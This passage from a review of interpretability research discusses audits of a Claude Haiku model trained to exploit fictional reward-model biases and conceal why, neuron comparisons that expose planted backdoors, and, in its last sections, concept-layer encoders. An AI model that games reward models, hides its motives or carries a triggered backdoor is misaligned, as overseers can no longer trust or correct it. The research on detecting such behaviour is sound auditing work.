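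Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained for this purpose. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model, and could question it and use different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases.

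| Training data the investigator could search | Effect of adding the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Investigators could find the cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, since searching the text already worked well |
| All training data | Higher success rate |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected those habits. In earlier research on the same task, sparse autoencoders had helped only when their own training data included the fictional documents, so the autoencoders may have served mainly to search those documents.

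The result for the natural language autoencoder is impressive, but it is not clear that the tool was reading the hidden state. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so its mention of the Oxford study may have come from what it had already learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this inherited knowledge and suggest that training the autoencoder brought it out. That may be good enough for an investigator, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what a particular hidden state contains.

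The scoring may also have favoured the autoencoder. An earlier scoring guide gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, in the researchers' view, so they added a rule to credit it. They adjusted the guide until it matched their own judgments of 22 reports, then kept it fixed for the main comparison. The autoencoder helped investigators connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. This advantage also depended on the choice of layer. A version trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of a reward model.

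J-space readings also gave clues to planted behaviours in two other models. They included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one with a tendency to write malicious code. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers knew what to look for, so a blind investigation would be a harder test.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing the neurons of altered models with those of the originals helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They had planted some of these behaviours as backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger. This comparison needs a copy of the model from before the change, which is not available if the unwanted behaviour was there from the start. In a separate test, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually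 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

All these tests measure whether a tool helps someone find one unusual behaviour, which is much easier than explaining the whole network. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, built from interpretable components, but it now puts less emphasis on that goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

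### Encoders with and without a concept layer

None of the studies discussed so far compares the encoders of a hybrid network and a matched ordinary network to see which is easier to interpret. Koh and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on birds with shuffled backgrounds, but measured errors and did not examine how the encoders worked. Madsen and colleagues trained similar transformers with and without a concept module and compared how well they predicted text. Gao and colleagues used a suitable design, matching sparse and ordinary models on ability and then comparing the sizes of their circuits, but their sparse models have no concept layer.

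A concept layer might help researchers interpret the encoder, because they could trace "black wings" backwards from a labelled unit without first having to find where the network represents it. Training on 112 attributes might also encourage the encoder to keep them separate in earlier layers. But if the encoder recognises the species first and then fills in its usual attributes, tracing the "black wings" unit backwards would lead to a mixture of evidence about the whole bird.

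In Cammarata's account of InceptionV1, changes to the architecture made the last layer readable without any concept labels. If other encoders behave the same way, choices that designers make for ordinary engineering reasons could affect an encoder's readability more than the concept layer that follows it does.
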